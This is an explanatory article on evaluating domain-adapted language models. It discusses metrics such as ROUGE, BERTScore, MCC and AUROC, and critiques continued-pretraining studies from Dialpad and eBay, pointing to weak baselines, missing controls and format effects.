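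BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase. It uses a language model to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on context, then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" probably have similar representations, so BERTScore may also fail to penalise the wrong day. Its values often lie in a narrow range. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer support, fine-tuning raised a model's ROUGE-1 on internal tasks from 45.8 to 66.0 and its BERTScore from 87.6 to 93.3. The scale also varies between papers. BERTScores at Dialpad run from about 41 to 74, so comparing a 74 there with an 88 elsewhere doesn't show which model is better.

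AlignScore measures whether a summary is consistent with its source, using a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. It could catch the wrong day, but it doesn't check what the summary leaves out, so a summary that only repeats the agent's greeting could score very well.

### Preference by a judging model

A judging model is a language model that picks the better of two answers or scores each one. It can take the request into account and doesn't need a reference summary, but style also affects its choices.

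*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* tracked how quickly a judge's preference and medical accuracy improved as eight instruction-tuned Qwen models were adapted to German medicine. At 18 points in each model's training, GPT-5-mini compared the model's answers with those of the original. The preference score reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. Marks for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, but marks for factuality kept rising until the end. The shift in how often the model produced each token, which was measured without a judge, reached the 90% point after 1.9 billion tokens. The models apparently learned to sound like German medical writing before they learned much of the medicine. However, the two speeds could be compared directly in only six models, and the difference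 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Judging models and overlap scores can also favour different models. In *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (2026), continued pretraining consistently raised overlap scores on open-ended French medical questions, but the judging model favoured instruction-tuned models and models given both continued pretraining and fine-tuning. At Dialpad, a judging model favoured the adapted models on internal tasks, although ROUGE had barely changed for one of those models. When the two methods give different results, people who know the work need to read a sample of the answers.

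### Scores for choices and predictions

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Guessing sets a floor, which is 25% when there are four options. Accuracy is not very informative when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 10 of 100 Larkfield calls are complaints. A model that never reports a complaint is right 90% of the time, while one that finds six of the ten and raises four false alarms is right 92% of the time.

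$F_1$ separates these models better. It is the same average of precision and recall used in ROUGE, applied here to the complaints the model reports, and it is 0 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. But the score depends on which class the evaluator counts. If Larkfield calculates it for calls that are not complaints, the first model scores 0.95.

The Matthews correlation uses all four outcomes, namely true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) and true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$):

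$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect model scores 1. The model that never reports a complaint scores 0 by convention, whichever class counts as positive. The other model scores 0.56. For this reason, *Large corpora and large language models* (2024) recommends the measure for unbalanced data. Borggren and colleagues use it for news topics and quiz questions.

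Researchers often score the extraction of names or terms using $F_1$ with exact matching. If the annotators marked "pressure relief valve" and the model returns "relief valve", this counts as one false positive and one false negative. A model's score can therefore rise because it has learned the annotators' conventions, even if it is no better at finding parts in a text.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to models that estimate a risk for each case, such as a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

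AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. If a hospital adds many healthy patients whom any model would rank as low risk, AUROC rises although the model hasn't changed. A high AUROC can also come with many false alarms when the outcome is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the outcome, a model with an AUROC of about 0.93 might flag 80 of them and 990 patients without it, so about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

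### Relative and absolute gains

Relative gains can mislead when tests have very different starting scores, as they do in the Dialpad paper by Fu and colleagues. For example, an increase from 10 to 25 is 15 points, or 150%, while an increase from 55 to 57 is 2 points, or about 4%. The first gain looks about forty times as large as the second when both are given as percentages, although the first model still ends far below the second one's starting score.

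A gain in points can also mislead when the starting score is very low. A ROUGE-1 of 10 often means that the base model did not produce a usable summary. It may have stopped after a few words or kept writing long after the summary should have ended. Training that fixes this fault can add many points, but it would add little to a model that already wrote proper summaries.

A relative gain can also make an improvement look too small. On a four-option test, a rise from 26% to 28% is a relative gain of 8%, but it triples the margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Readers need the scores before and after training and, where there is one, the score from guessing.

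### Right answers in the wrong format

Most benchmarks mark answers with a program that looks for a particular format, such as an option letter or a record with named fields. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but uses the required format for only half of those. It scores 40%, the same as a model that answers 40 correctly and always uses the format.

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on Italian medical tasks. The researchers tested six models of one to two billion parameters and required every answer in JSON, a structured text format. When they only asked for JSON in the prompt, the three models without instruction tuning scored 0.0 on every task. They then tried fine-tuning, four worked examples in the prompt, and constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format.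 The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions for three of the models.

| | Gemma 3 1B, not instruction-tuned | Qwen3 1.7B, not instruction-tuned | Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Constrained decoding | 16.8 | 7.9 | 56.8 |
| Four examples | 23.2 | 12.3 | 44.4 |
| Four examples and constrained decoding | 23.2 | 13.3 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.4 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

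With four examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 14.8 points higher when constrained decoding enforced the output format. Its knowledge and prompt were the same, so this was clearly a format failure. The other Qwen model's scores are harder to interpret. Even with constrained decoding, it scored below chance on exam questions with four or five options, so valid JSON was not enough to make it answer the question. Fine-tuning then raised its score to 60.8%. The training set had only 434 exam questions, too few to teach that much medicine, so most of the increase probably came from learning how to answer.

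Worked examples show a model what the task means as well as the format of the answer, as Ferrazzi and colleagues point out. This may be why examples helped more on average than constrained decoding (9.4 points against 3.8). Continued pretraining may weaken a model's ability to use examples. In *Effect of Multilingual and Domain-adapted Continual Pre-training on Few-shot Promptability*, Yano and Miwa tested for this by comparing a biomedical adaptation of Llama 3 8B with its base model on the same tasks, both with examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. If the adapted model does worse only with examples in the prompt, that suggests it has become worse at using them rather than lost knowledge.

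Larkfield should therefore test both of its models with a plain request, constrained decoding and examples. If the adapted model scores higher only with the plain request, it has probably learned the format. Larkfield should also report how many answers the marking program couldn't parse. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) lists the share of invalid outputs beside accuracy. One of its small models, trained on English reasoning examples, left about 12% of its reasoning outputs unfinished, while the version trained on Swedish left at most 2.7% unfinished. An accuracy gap between those two versions could come partly from the unfinished outputs.

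### Tests built from the training text

A public benchmark may test facts that are not in the private text. If the adapted model shows no gain, it may have failed to learn from the text, or the text may not have contained the answers. One way to tell is to test the model on questions written from the training text.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, automated this with AdaXEval, which they applied to 10,000 biomedical abstracts that exist in both English and Japanese. Software selected sentences that mention at least two biomedical terms, and three language models judged which of these state a fact. GPT-4.1 then wrote the questions, each with three wrong options, and a filter removed poor items. This left 3,236 facts from the English text and 2,553 from the Japanese.

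The method tests each fact in three ways. For verbatim recall, the model fills a blank in a sentence almost identical to the one in the training text, such as a sentence saying that insulin can control blood sugar. For recall under paraphrase, it answers a question in different words, such as which substance helps to manage glycaemic levels. For recall in another language, it answers the paraphrased question in the language it was not trained on. The researchers calculate the model's average loss per token for each of the four options and count the option with the lowest loss as its answer. Because the model doesn't write an answer, format failure cannot affect the score.

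Researchers continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Japanese–English model on half a billion tokens in one language, repeated four times, and did the same separately for the other language.

| | Trained on English | Trained on Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 36.1% to 59.6% | 45.7% to 75.9% |
| Recall under paraphrase | 32.6% to 54.7% | 34.9% to 53.8% |
| Recall in the other language | up 3.6 points | up 3.1 points |

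In English, the model gained almost as much on paraphrases as on the original wording, so it had not merely memorised sentences. In Japanese, about a third of the gain disappeared on paraphrases. Little carried over to the other language, and the small net gain combines larger gains and losses. After training on English, the model correctly answered 12.7% of the Japanese questions that it had previously got wrong, but it now missed 9.2% that it had previously got right. Adding medical translations to the training text improved transfer from English to Japanese by only about three points and doubled the cost of training.

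Loss can also mislead. On the verbatim test, the loss on correct answers fell early in training and then rose, which would normally suggest that the model was getting worse. But accuracy kept improving for some time afterwards because the loss on the wrong options rose faster. Zhao and colleagues call this "loss shielding".

The paraphrase results probably partly reflect practice, because the training text included questions and answers generated from the abstracts, so the model had seen its facts in question form. To check quality, the first author rated only 50 items per language, with help from chatbots on medical points. The English wrong options averaged only 2.16 out of 3 for plausibility, so some questions may be answerable by elimination.

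All the facts in AdaXEval come from the training text, so a good score is not evidence of transfer to an unseen task. The score can, however, help explain why transfer failed. If the adapted model cannot answer reworded questions about fault codes in Larkfield's calls, it has not learned them in a usable form, and training on more varied wordings may help. If it can answer them but has not improved at listing promises, learning more facts is unlikely to help.

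## Call transcripts at Dialpad: gains on a public meeting benchmark

Dialpad, the business phone company, published two studies in 2025 in which small language models trained further on its call transcripts scored much higher on a public benchmark of meeting summaries. Dialpad did not train the models on the benchmark, so the higher scores could be a sign of transfer. But without the extra training, the models scored far below similar models that Dialpad and other teams had tested on the same meetings. Much of the gain may come from fixing whatever was wrong with the original models.

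### The DACP experiment

Fu and colleagues call their method domain-adaptive continual pre-training, or DACP. They sampled 50 million English transcripts of calls that lasted at least two minutes and had at least two speakers. They kept the 25 million that scored highest on a measure of linguistic variety, about 25 billion tokens, and masked or replaced names and other personal details. As replay, they added 25 billion tokens drawn at random from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, neither of which had been instruction-tuned, for one pass through the mixture.

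Next, they fine-tuned each adapted model and its base model on the same 84,585 examples. The examples covered various tasks on conversations, plus general requests meant to preserve the models' ability to follow other instructions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and human reviewers checked and refined them. Each comparison is therefore between a base model that was only fine-tuned and the same model that went through DACP before fine-tuning.

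Two of the four tests use Dialpad's own calls, and the fine-tuning set included examples for both. In one, the model lists things to do after a call, and in the other it summarises a support call, sometimes to a set length or format.

The other two tests come from QMSum, a public benchmark. *QMSum* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2021) collected 232 meetings of three kinds: design meetings for a remote control, weekly research group meetings, and committee hearings in the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. Students wrote questions about each meeting and a short summary answering each one. The transcripts average about 9,000 words and the summaries 70. The second test, QMSum-I, comes from an earlier Dialpad paper, *Tiny Titans* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2024). It asks for a long, medium or short summary of a whole meeting, and GPT-4 wrote the reference summaries.

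Both public tests are fairly similar to the fine-tuning tasks. QMSum-I tests a trained task on a new dataset, since the fine-tuning examples from support calls also ask for long, medium and short summaries, in nearly the same words. QMSum is somewhat less similar, because most of its summaries must answer a question about one part of the meeting.

| ROUGE-1 (number of test items) | Llama, fine-tuned only | Llama, DACP and fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned only | Mistral, DACP and fine-tuned |
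|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action items (120) | 56.31 | 56.83 | 53.95 | 57.36 |
| Support-call summaries (204) | 59.07 | 59.39 | 56.71 | 59.04 |
| QMSum (281) | 18.38 | 23.61 | 8.79 | 23.39 |
| QMSum-I (111) | 24.19 | 35.20 | 11.47 | 27.27 |

Llama's scores barely changed on Dialpad's own tasks, while Mistral's rose by 2 to 3 points. Gains on the public datasets ranged from 5 to 16 points.

On the public data, Fu and colleagues report average ROUGE-1 gains of 38% for Llama and 150% for Mistral. These figures match the table, where Llama's two public scores average 21.3 without DACP and 29.4 with it, and Mistral's average 10.1 and 25.3. Mistral's gain is about four times Llama's as a percentage but about twice Llama's in points (15.2 against 8.1), because Mistral started from a lower score.

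Mistral's summaries did not become more accurate on AlignScore, the study's only measure of accuracy, which measures consistency with the transcript. Its score went from 15.3 to 15.0 on QMSum and from 55.4 to 55.2 on QMSum-I, while its ROUGE-1 more than doubled on both. Llama's AlignScore rose from 10.2 to 10.8 on QMSum and from 41.1 to 52.3 on QMSum-I. On Dialpad's own tasks, AlignScore rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points for both models.

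Fu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between answers from models with and without DACP. It preferred the DACP answer in 45% of cases and the other answer in 29%. They ran this comparison only on Dialpad's own tasks, so it doesn't cover the public meetings, where the scores are hardest to interpret.

Fu and colleagues conclude that DACP helps a model generalise to datasets and tasks outside the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning the models identically is a strength of the design. But they did not score any model before fine-tuning, so the study has only four of the eight scores described earlier. The DACP models could also be ahead because fine-tuning damaged them less.

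### The general text that the comparison models never received

The comparison models received none of the 50 billion tokens, half of which were unrelated to phone calls. FineWeb-Edu is largely clear explanatory prose, and training on it might help a model write a readable summary after fine-tuning. Passage length could matter too. Fu and colleagues trained on passages of up to 8,000 tokens, and a QMSum transcript averages about 12,000, so the extra training might help a model handle long meetings regardless of the passages' subject.

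A control run on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu alone would test this, but the study did not include one. The scores on Dialpad's own tasks are weak evidence that Llama learned little from the calls. If it had learned much, one might expect a clear gain on other calls from the same company, but it gained only 0.5 and 0.3 points there. The larger gains came on parliamentary hearings and discussions of remote controls. But the fine-tuning examples may already have taught Llama most of what it needed for the company's tasks, leaving little for the transcripts to add. In that case, a real benefit could appear only on tasks without such examples.

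The general text could also have exposed the adapted models, but not the unadapted ones, to test material. The parliamentary hearings are public documents, and a large web collection may contain some of them. Fu and colleagues do not report checking for overlap between FineWeb-Edu and QMSum. Any overlap would probably have a limited effect, since most of the test questions concern the other two kinds of meeting.

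### Comparison models that scored below unchanged ones

Dialpad's researchers had already tested unchanged models on the same 281 questions in *Query-OPT* (Laskar, Khasanova and colleagues, 2024), which compared instruction-tuned models from several developers. Fu and colleagues reused its prompts. *Tiny Titans* gives similar scores for QMSum-I.

| ROUGE-1 | QMSum | QMSum-I |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3, fine-tuned only | 8.8 | 11.5 |
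| Mistral 7B v0.3, DACP and fine-tuned | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct, unchanged (Laskar and colleagues) | 26.4 | – |
| GPT-4o, unchanged (Laskar and colleagues) | 26.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned only | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DACP and fine-tuned | 23.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, unchanged (*Tiny Titans*) | – | 35.7 |

The publicly available instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored three times as high on QMSum as Dialpad's fine-tuned comparison model, and three points higher than the model with DACP. Laskar and colleagues gave it up to 20,000 tokens of input, enough for most whole meetings, which may have helped. But on QMSum-I, Llama 2 7B Chat could take in only about the first third of an average meeting, and it still matched the newer Llama with DACP and beat the version without DACP by 11 points.

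Results from outside Dialpad are in the same range. In *Reasoning or Not?* (2025), GPT-4o scored from 24.3 on research meetings to 30.8 on product meetings, and Qwen2.5-32B from 22.9 to 30.3. Compared with these scores, 18.4 is low, and 8.8 suggests that the model was not doing the task properly.

Answer length is a likely cause. Laskar and colleagues found that models asked one question at a time wrote 162 words on average, compared with 65 in the human summaries. When the models had to answer all the questions about a meeting in one response, they wrote 74 words per answer and their scores rose. GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 rose from 26.8 to 31.6, almost as large a gain as Llama's from DACP on QMSum. Yet people who compared GPT-4o's answers from both set-ups had no preference in 69% of cases.

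On QMSum-I, the comparison models may have written too little. Dialpad's calls are short, and *Tiny Titans* built a dataset from them whose reference summaries average 87 words, compared with 335 in QMSum-I. If the comparison Mistral wrote only 25 words per meeting and 80% of them appeared in the reference, its ROUGE-1 would be about 11. If the adapted Mistral wrote 70 words with the same share of matches, it would score about 28. The actual scores were 11.5 and 27.3. Other combinations of length and quality would give the same scores, but this one also fits the flat AlignScore, because writing more sentences of the same quality would not necessarily change their consistency with the transcript.

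Length probably does not explain the whole gain. Llama's AlignScore on QMSum-I rose by 11 points, so its longer or better-formed summaries were also more faithful to the meetings. Fu and colleagues could largely settle the question by publishing the length of each model's answers and how many were empty or unfinished.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in this way. In Dialpad's second study, Khasanova and colleagues took a version of Mistral Instruct that had been fine-tuned only on QMSum and asked it to classify phone calls. The unchanged model had an average $F_1$ of 35.5, but the fine-tuned one scored 0.0, almost certainly because it no longer answered with the category names. Fine-tuning on meetings can even hurt meeting summaries. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) fine-tuned Mistral Instruct separately on five collections of meetings. The models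 fine-tuned on the smallest collections did worse than the unchanged model.

Dialpad's 84,585 examples were much more varied than either of these training sets, so they probably did less harm. But they may have been too few, or too unlike long meetings, to teach a model with no instruction tuning how to handle a new request. Either way, a company in Dialpad's position would want to know how the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral perform after the same fine-tuning. If they do as well as the models with DACP, training on the 50 billion tokens mostly supplied an ability that the company could have had by starting from the instruction-tuned versions.

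Another weakness of QMSum-I is that GPT-4 wrote both its reference summaries and the answers in the fine-tuning set, so part of the score depends on how closely a model imitates GPT-4. Laskar and colleagues did not use ROUGE on this dataset because its references were synthetic. Both the adapted and the comparison models learned from GPT-4's answers, so rewarding imitation doesn't obviously favour DACP, but the human-written summaries in QMSum are a better test.

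### Whether chance could explain the gains

Fu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so estimating the error requires an assumption. Suppose the difference in ROUGE-1 between the two versions of a model varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the 281 questions were independent, the standard error of the average gain would be 0.9 points. But they concern only 35 meetings. In the worst case, where the difference is the same for every question about a meeting, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

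Llama's 5.2-point gain on QMSum would then have a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 10.2. QMSum-I has 111 items, covering 37 meetings at three summary lengths each, which gives a similar standard error. The gains of 11.0 and 15.8 points on QMSum-I are much larger than that, as is Mistral's 14.6-point gain on QMSum, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the public results. On Dialpad's own tasks, the same assumption gives standard errors of 1.4 and 1.1 points. Llama's gains on these tasks are too small to distinguish from zero, and Mistral's are a little over two standard errors.

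Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The study gives one score for each model, with no repeated runs. For a model close to failing, the range between seeds could be wider than the 7.7 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found. Such a model might stop after one sentence when trained with one seed and write a full paragraph when trained with another, so the score of 8.8 could partly reflect an unlucky run. Sood and colleagues repeated part of their meeting experiments with two extra seeds and report bootstrap intervals where they matter.

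All four scores on the public datasets improved, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. But the four results are not independent, because both datasets draw on the same pool of meetings and every comparison is between the same two models.

### The test of data size

Fu and colleagues also trained on smaller mixtures. They compared 1, 5 and 50 billion tokens and concluded that more data is generally more useful for both models.

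The mixture was half call transcripts and half general text at every size, so the general text also grew from 0.5 to 25 billion tokens. A rising score could come from the transcripts, the general text or longer training. To isolate the effect of the transcripts, Dialpad would have to hold the general text at 25 billion tokens and vary only the transcripts.

The paper also shows only one task per model, action items for Llama and QMSum for Mistral. Training on the full 50 billion tokens raised Llama's score on action items by 0.5 points, so any trend there is probably too small to separate from noise. Mistral's trend starts from the comparison model that scored 8.8, so it may show how much training it takes to restore normal answers rather than how much keeps improving a model that already works. Llama's QMSum results at the three sizes would have been more informative, because its comparison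 model was closer to normal.

### DACIP-RC and training on written exercises

Khasanova and colleagues presented DACIP-RC at a conference in November 2025. The method trains models on reading exercises about transcripts instead of on the raw transcripts. Other researchers had already tried this idea on other kinds of text.

The team wrote 41 prompt templates and gave them to GPT-4o-mini together with anonymised transcripts. The model then produced tasks and answers. Some tasks ask for the main topic of a call or the time of a meeting, while others ask why a customer refused an offer, or require the model to put parts of a conversation back in order. The result was over 26 million training items, with an average of 1,448 tokens of transcript and instructions and 107 tokens of answer. (Khasanova and colleagues put the total at roughly 25 billion tokens, although these averages imply about 40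 billion.)

DACIP-RC trains the model to predict only the answers, using the private transcripts as input. This makes the method closer to very large-scale instruction tuning than to continued pretraining on raw text.

They applied the method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested both without further fine-tuning. They report results for the original instruction-tuned model but not for the original base model.

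| | Llama Instruct, unchanged | Llama Instruct with DACIP-RC | Llama without instruction tuning, with DACIP-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of call ($F_1$) | 13.85 | 46.23 | 42.36 |
| Purpose of call ($F_1$) | 26.46 | 53.31 | 54.09 |
| Explanation of purpose (ROUGE-2) | 13.71 | 14.08 | 15.34 |
| Action items (ROUGE-2) | 16.02 | 23.89 | 16.40 |
| Support-call summaries (ROUGE-2) | 23.22 | 19.46 | 20.46 |
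| Business-meeting summaries (ROUGE-2) | 15.27 | 17.68 | 17.05 |
| Average of these six internal tests | 18.09 | 29.11 | 27.62 |
| QMSum (ROUGE-1) | 11.16 | 27.57 | 18.09 |

The instruction-tuned model's average $F_1$ on the two classification tasks rose from 20.16 to 49.77. These two tasks account for about 90% of its gain on the six internal tests. Its average on the four writing tasks rose by only 1.7 points, and its support-call summaries got worse.

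The unchanged Llama looks weak here too. Unchanged Mistral Instruct averaged 35.5 on the same two classification tasks, halfway between the unchanged and adapted Llama. On QMSum, the unchanged Llama scored 11.16, less than half of Mistral Instruct's score at Dialpad a year earlier.

Other researchers have published much higher QMSum scores for the same Llama model than the ROUGE-L of 7.7 that Khasanova and colleagues report. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) and *DropKV* (2026), two papers on reducing the memory that models use, tested the model on LongBench, a collection of long-document tests that includes QMSum. Before any memory reduction, it scored 25.5 and 25.3 respectively on ROUGE-L.

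LongBench uses a different set-up, so these scores are not directly comparable. Mistral Instruct allows a rough conversion, as it scored 25.8 on LongBench and 17.0 ROUGE-L in Dialpad's evaluation. If the same ratio holds for Llama, it should have scored about 17 in Dialpad's evaluation. The version with DACIP-RC scored 17.95. On this estimate, most of the gain on QMSum brought the model back to its normal level, and only about one point was improvement beyond that level.

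Output format can matter a lot in Dialpad's tests. When Khasanova and colleagues applied constrained decoding to the adapted model, its ROUGE-2 on action items rose from 16.7 to 26.7 and its $F_1$ on questions about calls rose from 0.46 to 0.70. The gain on action items is larger than the gain from DACIP-RC on the same task, and it required no further training. The unchanged Llama might also have done much better with similar help.

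As the judge on 500 internal items, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model adapted with DACIP-RC an average of 4.07 out of 5 and the unchanged model 2.08. It preferred the adapted model's answer 85% of the time overall and 94% of the time on support-call summaries, although the adapted model's ROUGE-2 score had fallen on those summaries. Khasanova and colleagues attribute the fall to shorter summaries, and they had told the judge to consider conciseness. The judge's preference may well reflect something users would like, but it is weak evidence that the adapted model understood the calls better.

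They also tested the model on medical tasks. Its accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, was 57.8%, compared with 55.0% for unchanged Llama. On MediQA-QS, which asks for summaries of patients' questions, ROUGE-2 rose from 7.76 to 9.32. The scores for the unchanged model come from another paper, so differences in prompts or scoring could explain gaps this small. PubMedQA tests usually use 500 questions, which would give this comparison a standard error of about 3 points. The results suggest that DACIP-RC did not cause severe forgetting on tasks of this kind. They are weak evidence of transfer to medicine and don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or programming.

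### Whether summarising was an unseen task

In one of the sample exercises in DACIP-RC, the model has to identify the topics of a call and write a two-sentence summary of each. Many QMSum questions similarly require a summary of what a group said about a topic, so by Wei and colleagues' standard, summarising was a trained task. QMSum was a new dataset, though, with longer conversations and more speakers than the training calls.

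The classification tasks also resemble the training exercises, although they are labelled "zero-shot". The exercises include multiple-choice questions and questions about the speakers' goals, which help prepare the model to choose a call's purpose from a list. The model had not trained on examples with Dialpad's exact categories, so the test still measures whether it can apply this practice to a new list. Fine-tuning both models on the same few thousand labelled calls, following Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy, would show how much of the 30-point gap comes from familiarity with this kind of question.

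### The comparison with next-token training

To test whether the focus on answers mattered, Khasanova and colleagues trained another Llama on the same transcripts, tasks and answers, but applied the next-token loss to all the text. It averaged 18.5 on the internal tests, compared with 29.1 for DACIP-RC.

In the paper's main results, the 29.11 average is for the DACIP-RC model that started from instruction-tuned Llama, whereas the next-token model started from Llama without instruction tuning. The DACIP-RC model with the same starting point as the next-token model averaged 27.62, which reduces the gap from 10.6 to 9.1 points.

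The gap is still large, and the comparison is useful because both models were trained on the same material. Answers make up only about 7% of the tokens in an average item, so the next-token model spent most of its training predicting transcripts and instructions, which did little for its ability to carry out tasks on request. But the experiment does not test DACP's approach, which includes replay and then fine-tunes the model. Next-token training might have taught the model something about calls that would show only after fine-tuning. Khasanova and colleagues also don't report how Llama without instruction tuning scored before this training, so it is unclear whether the next-token model improved at all.

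### How much came from GPT-4o-mini

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than Llama, wrote every answer in DACIP-RC's training data. The adapted Llama may have outperformed the unchanged one because it learned about business calls, or because it learned to imitate how GPT-4o-mini reads a text and phrases an answer. Such imitation can bring real improvement, as it did for the models that Wang and Heckel tested. But a company could probably get much of that benefit without private data, by having GPT-4o-mini write exercises about public conversations.

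The study lacks two controls. One would train a third Llama on the same number of such exercises, made from the same 41 templates, to show how much the private calls added. The other would have Llama write the exercises and answers itself, which would remove the stronger model but keep the calls.

Its test of data size offers some indirect evidence that the instruction-tuned Llama mainly learned how to answer, rather than absorbing knowledge of Dialpad's calls. That model made a large gain early and then almost stopped improving, while the Llama without instruction tuning kept improving as the number of exercises grew. If the instruction-tuned model had mainly been absorbing knowledge of the calls, new ones should have kept helping. The early plateau fits better with learning how to answer, which takes far fewer examples.

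## Marketplace listings, a newspaper archive and product manuals

eBay and the Swedish publisher Bonnier News both report clear gains on tests they built themselves. Unlike Dialpad in its DACP study, they tested their models straight after continued pretraining, with worked examples in most prompts, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the gains. But the tests use the same kind of material as the training text, and the adapted models got worse at some other things.

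### eBay's five listing tests

Herold and colleagues further trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 on one trillion tokens. Half the tokens came from general text and the other half mostly from eBay listings and product reviews, plus web pages that a classifier had identified as related to e-commerce. eBay calls the adapted models e-Llama.

A listing has a title, a category, a price and a set of named fields, such as "Brand". The researchers made five tests from these parts:

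- Aspect prediction: the model fills in a field. For a copy of the video game Dark Souls III, the right value for "Rating" is "M - Mature".
- Altered fields: the model picks the genuine listing out of four, after the researchers have changed a field in the other three.
- Selling price: the model picks the real price out of four. In the paper's example, a handbag sold for $816 and the wrong options are $81.60, $204 and $1,632.
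- Common values: the model names the most common values of a field in a category, such as the outer material of women's coats.
- Common values, multiple choice: the model picks the most common value out of four.

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to four complete texts, so it cannot lose points for a badly formatted answer. They chose the number of worked examples to suit the original Llama 3 8B, from none for prices to twenty for naming common values. Both decisions help this base model, which makes the gains from continued pretraining more convincing.

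| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | e-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | e-Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect prediction | 36.5 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
| Altered fields | 61.8 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 79.5 |
| Selling price | 50.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 65.7 |
| Common values | 27.4 | 37.8 | 35.2 | 49.9 |
| Common values, multiple choice | 55.3 | 67.4 | 61.9 | 71.5 |

Scores rose on all five tests at both model sizes. The adapted 8B model also beat the unchanged 70B model on all five, though by only 0.3 points on prices. This matters to a company that runs a model on millions of listings, because the 8B model is much cheaper to run. The paper does not give the number of test items, and each model was trained only once, but chance is unlikely to explain ten gains of 6 to 18 points.

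### How closely the tests repeat the listings

If eBay formatted its training listings in the obvious way, with the title followed by the fields, continued pretraining already trained the model on aspect prediction. For example, whenever a game's listing included "Rating:", training raised the probability of the value that followed. A new listing would then be a new example of a trained task, the lowest of the five grades of "unseen", even though nobody fine-tuned the model for that task. The paper shows the test prompts but no training listing, so readers cannot tell how similar the wording is.

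The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers removed the test listings from the training text. Removing them might not be enough, because many sellers offer the same product under nearly the same title.

The questions about common values are a little further from the training text, since no single listing contains the answer. But a model that has learned to predict fields tends to give the highest probability to the value it has seen most often, which is the correct answer here. The largest gains at both sizes were on aspect prediction, where the answer is the text that comes next in the listing. The smallest were on selling prices, which also depend on condition and demand.

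The scores also rose quickly, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning eBay's fields and their usual values. In a shorter experiment, Herold and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 8B on about 30 billion tokens, with an e-commerce share of between 10% and 75%. At 10%, or about 3 billion tokens of e-commerce text, the average on the five tests rose from 45.9 to 55.6. A full run on a trillion tokens, half of them e-commerce, reached 59.9. The 10% run therefore achieved about 70% of the full run's gain with less than 1% of the e-commerce text. The series did not include a run with no e-commerce text, which would have served as the general-text control.

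eBay has good reason to want a model that knows its fields, and Herold and colleagues chose the tests because they resemble the company's work. The results are weak evidence for tasks with other kinds of output, such as answering a buyer's question about a return. Even summarising product reviews would have been a more demanding test of transfer, and the training text contained plenty of reviews. Equal fine-tuning on a few thousand listings would help to separate knowledge of products from practice with the format.

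### Lower perplexity without better scores

Herold and colleagues also trained models on the full trillion tokens at three maximum learning rates (step sizes). They scored each model on held-out text and on tasks.

| Llama 3.0 8B | Perplexity, e-commerce | Perplexity, general | E-commerce tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.28 | 8.38 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| One tenth of Meta's rate | 2.03 | 6.43 | 59.9 | 42.0 |
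| Meta's rate | 2.01 | 6.48 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Ten times Meta's rate | 2.15 | 7.70 | 50.6 | 34.5 |

Meta's rate gave the lowest perplexity on e-commerce text, but the smaller rate gave better scores on the e-commerce tests. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The mismatch is clearer at the highest rate, which reduced e-commerce perplexity from 7.28 to 2.15, nearly as far as the other two, but produced only a third of the best gain on the tests. On general text, all three runs lowered perplexity but worsened the task scores. The models had become better at predicting eBay's selection of general text, which Herold and colleagues suspect is of slightly lower quality than Meta's.

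Perplexity tracked test scores better when the learning rate stayed the same. In the 30-billion-token experiment, raising the e-commerce share from 10% to 75% lowered e-commerce perplexity from 2.75 to 2.40 and raised the test average from 55.6 to 57.6. Perplexity may help a company compare different amounts of the same kind of training, but it can fail to reflect damage from a harsher training method.

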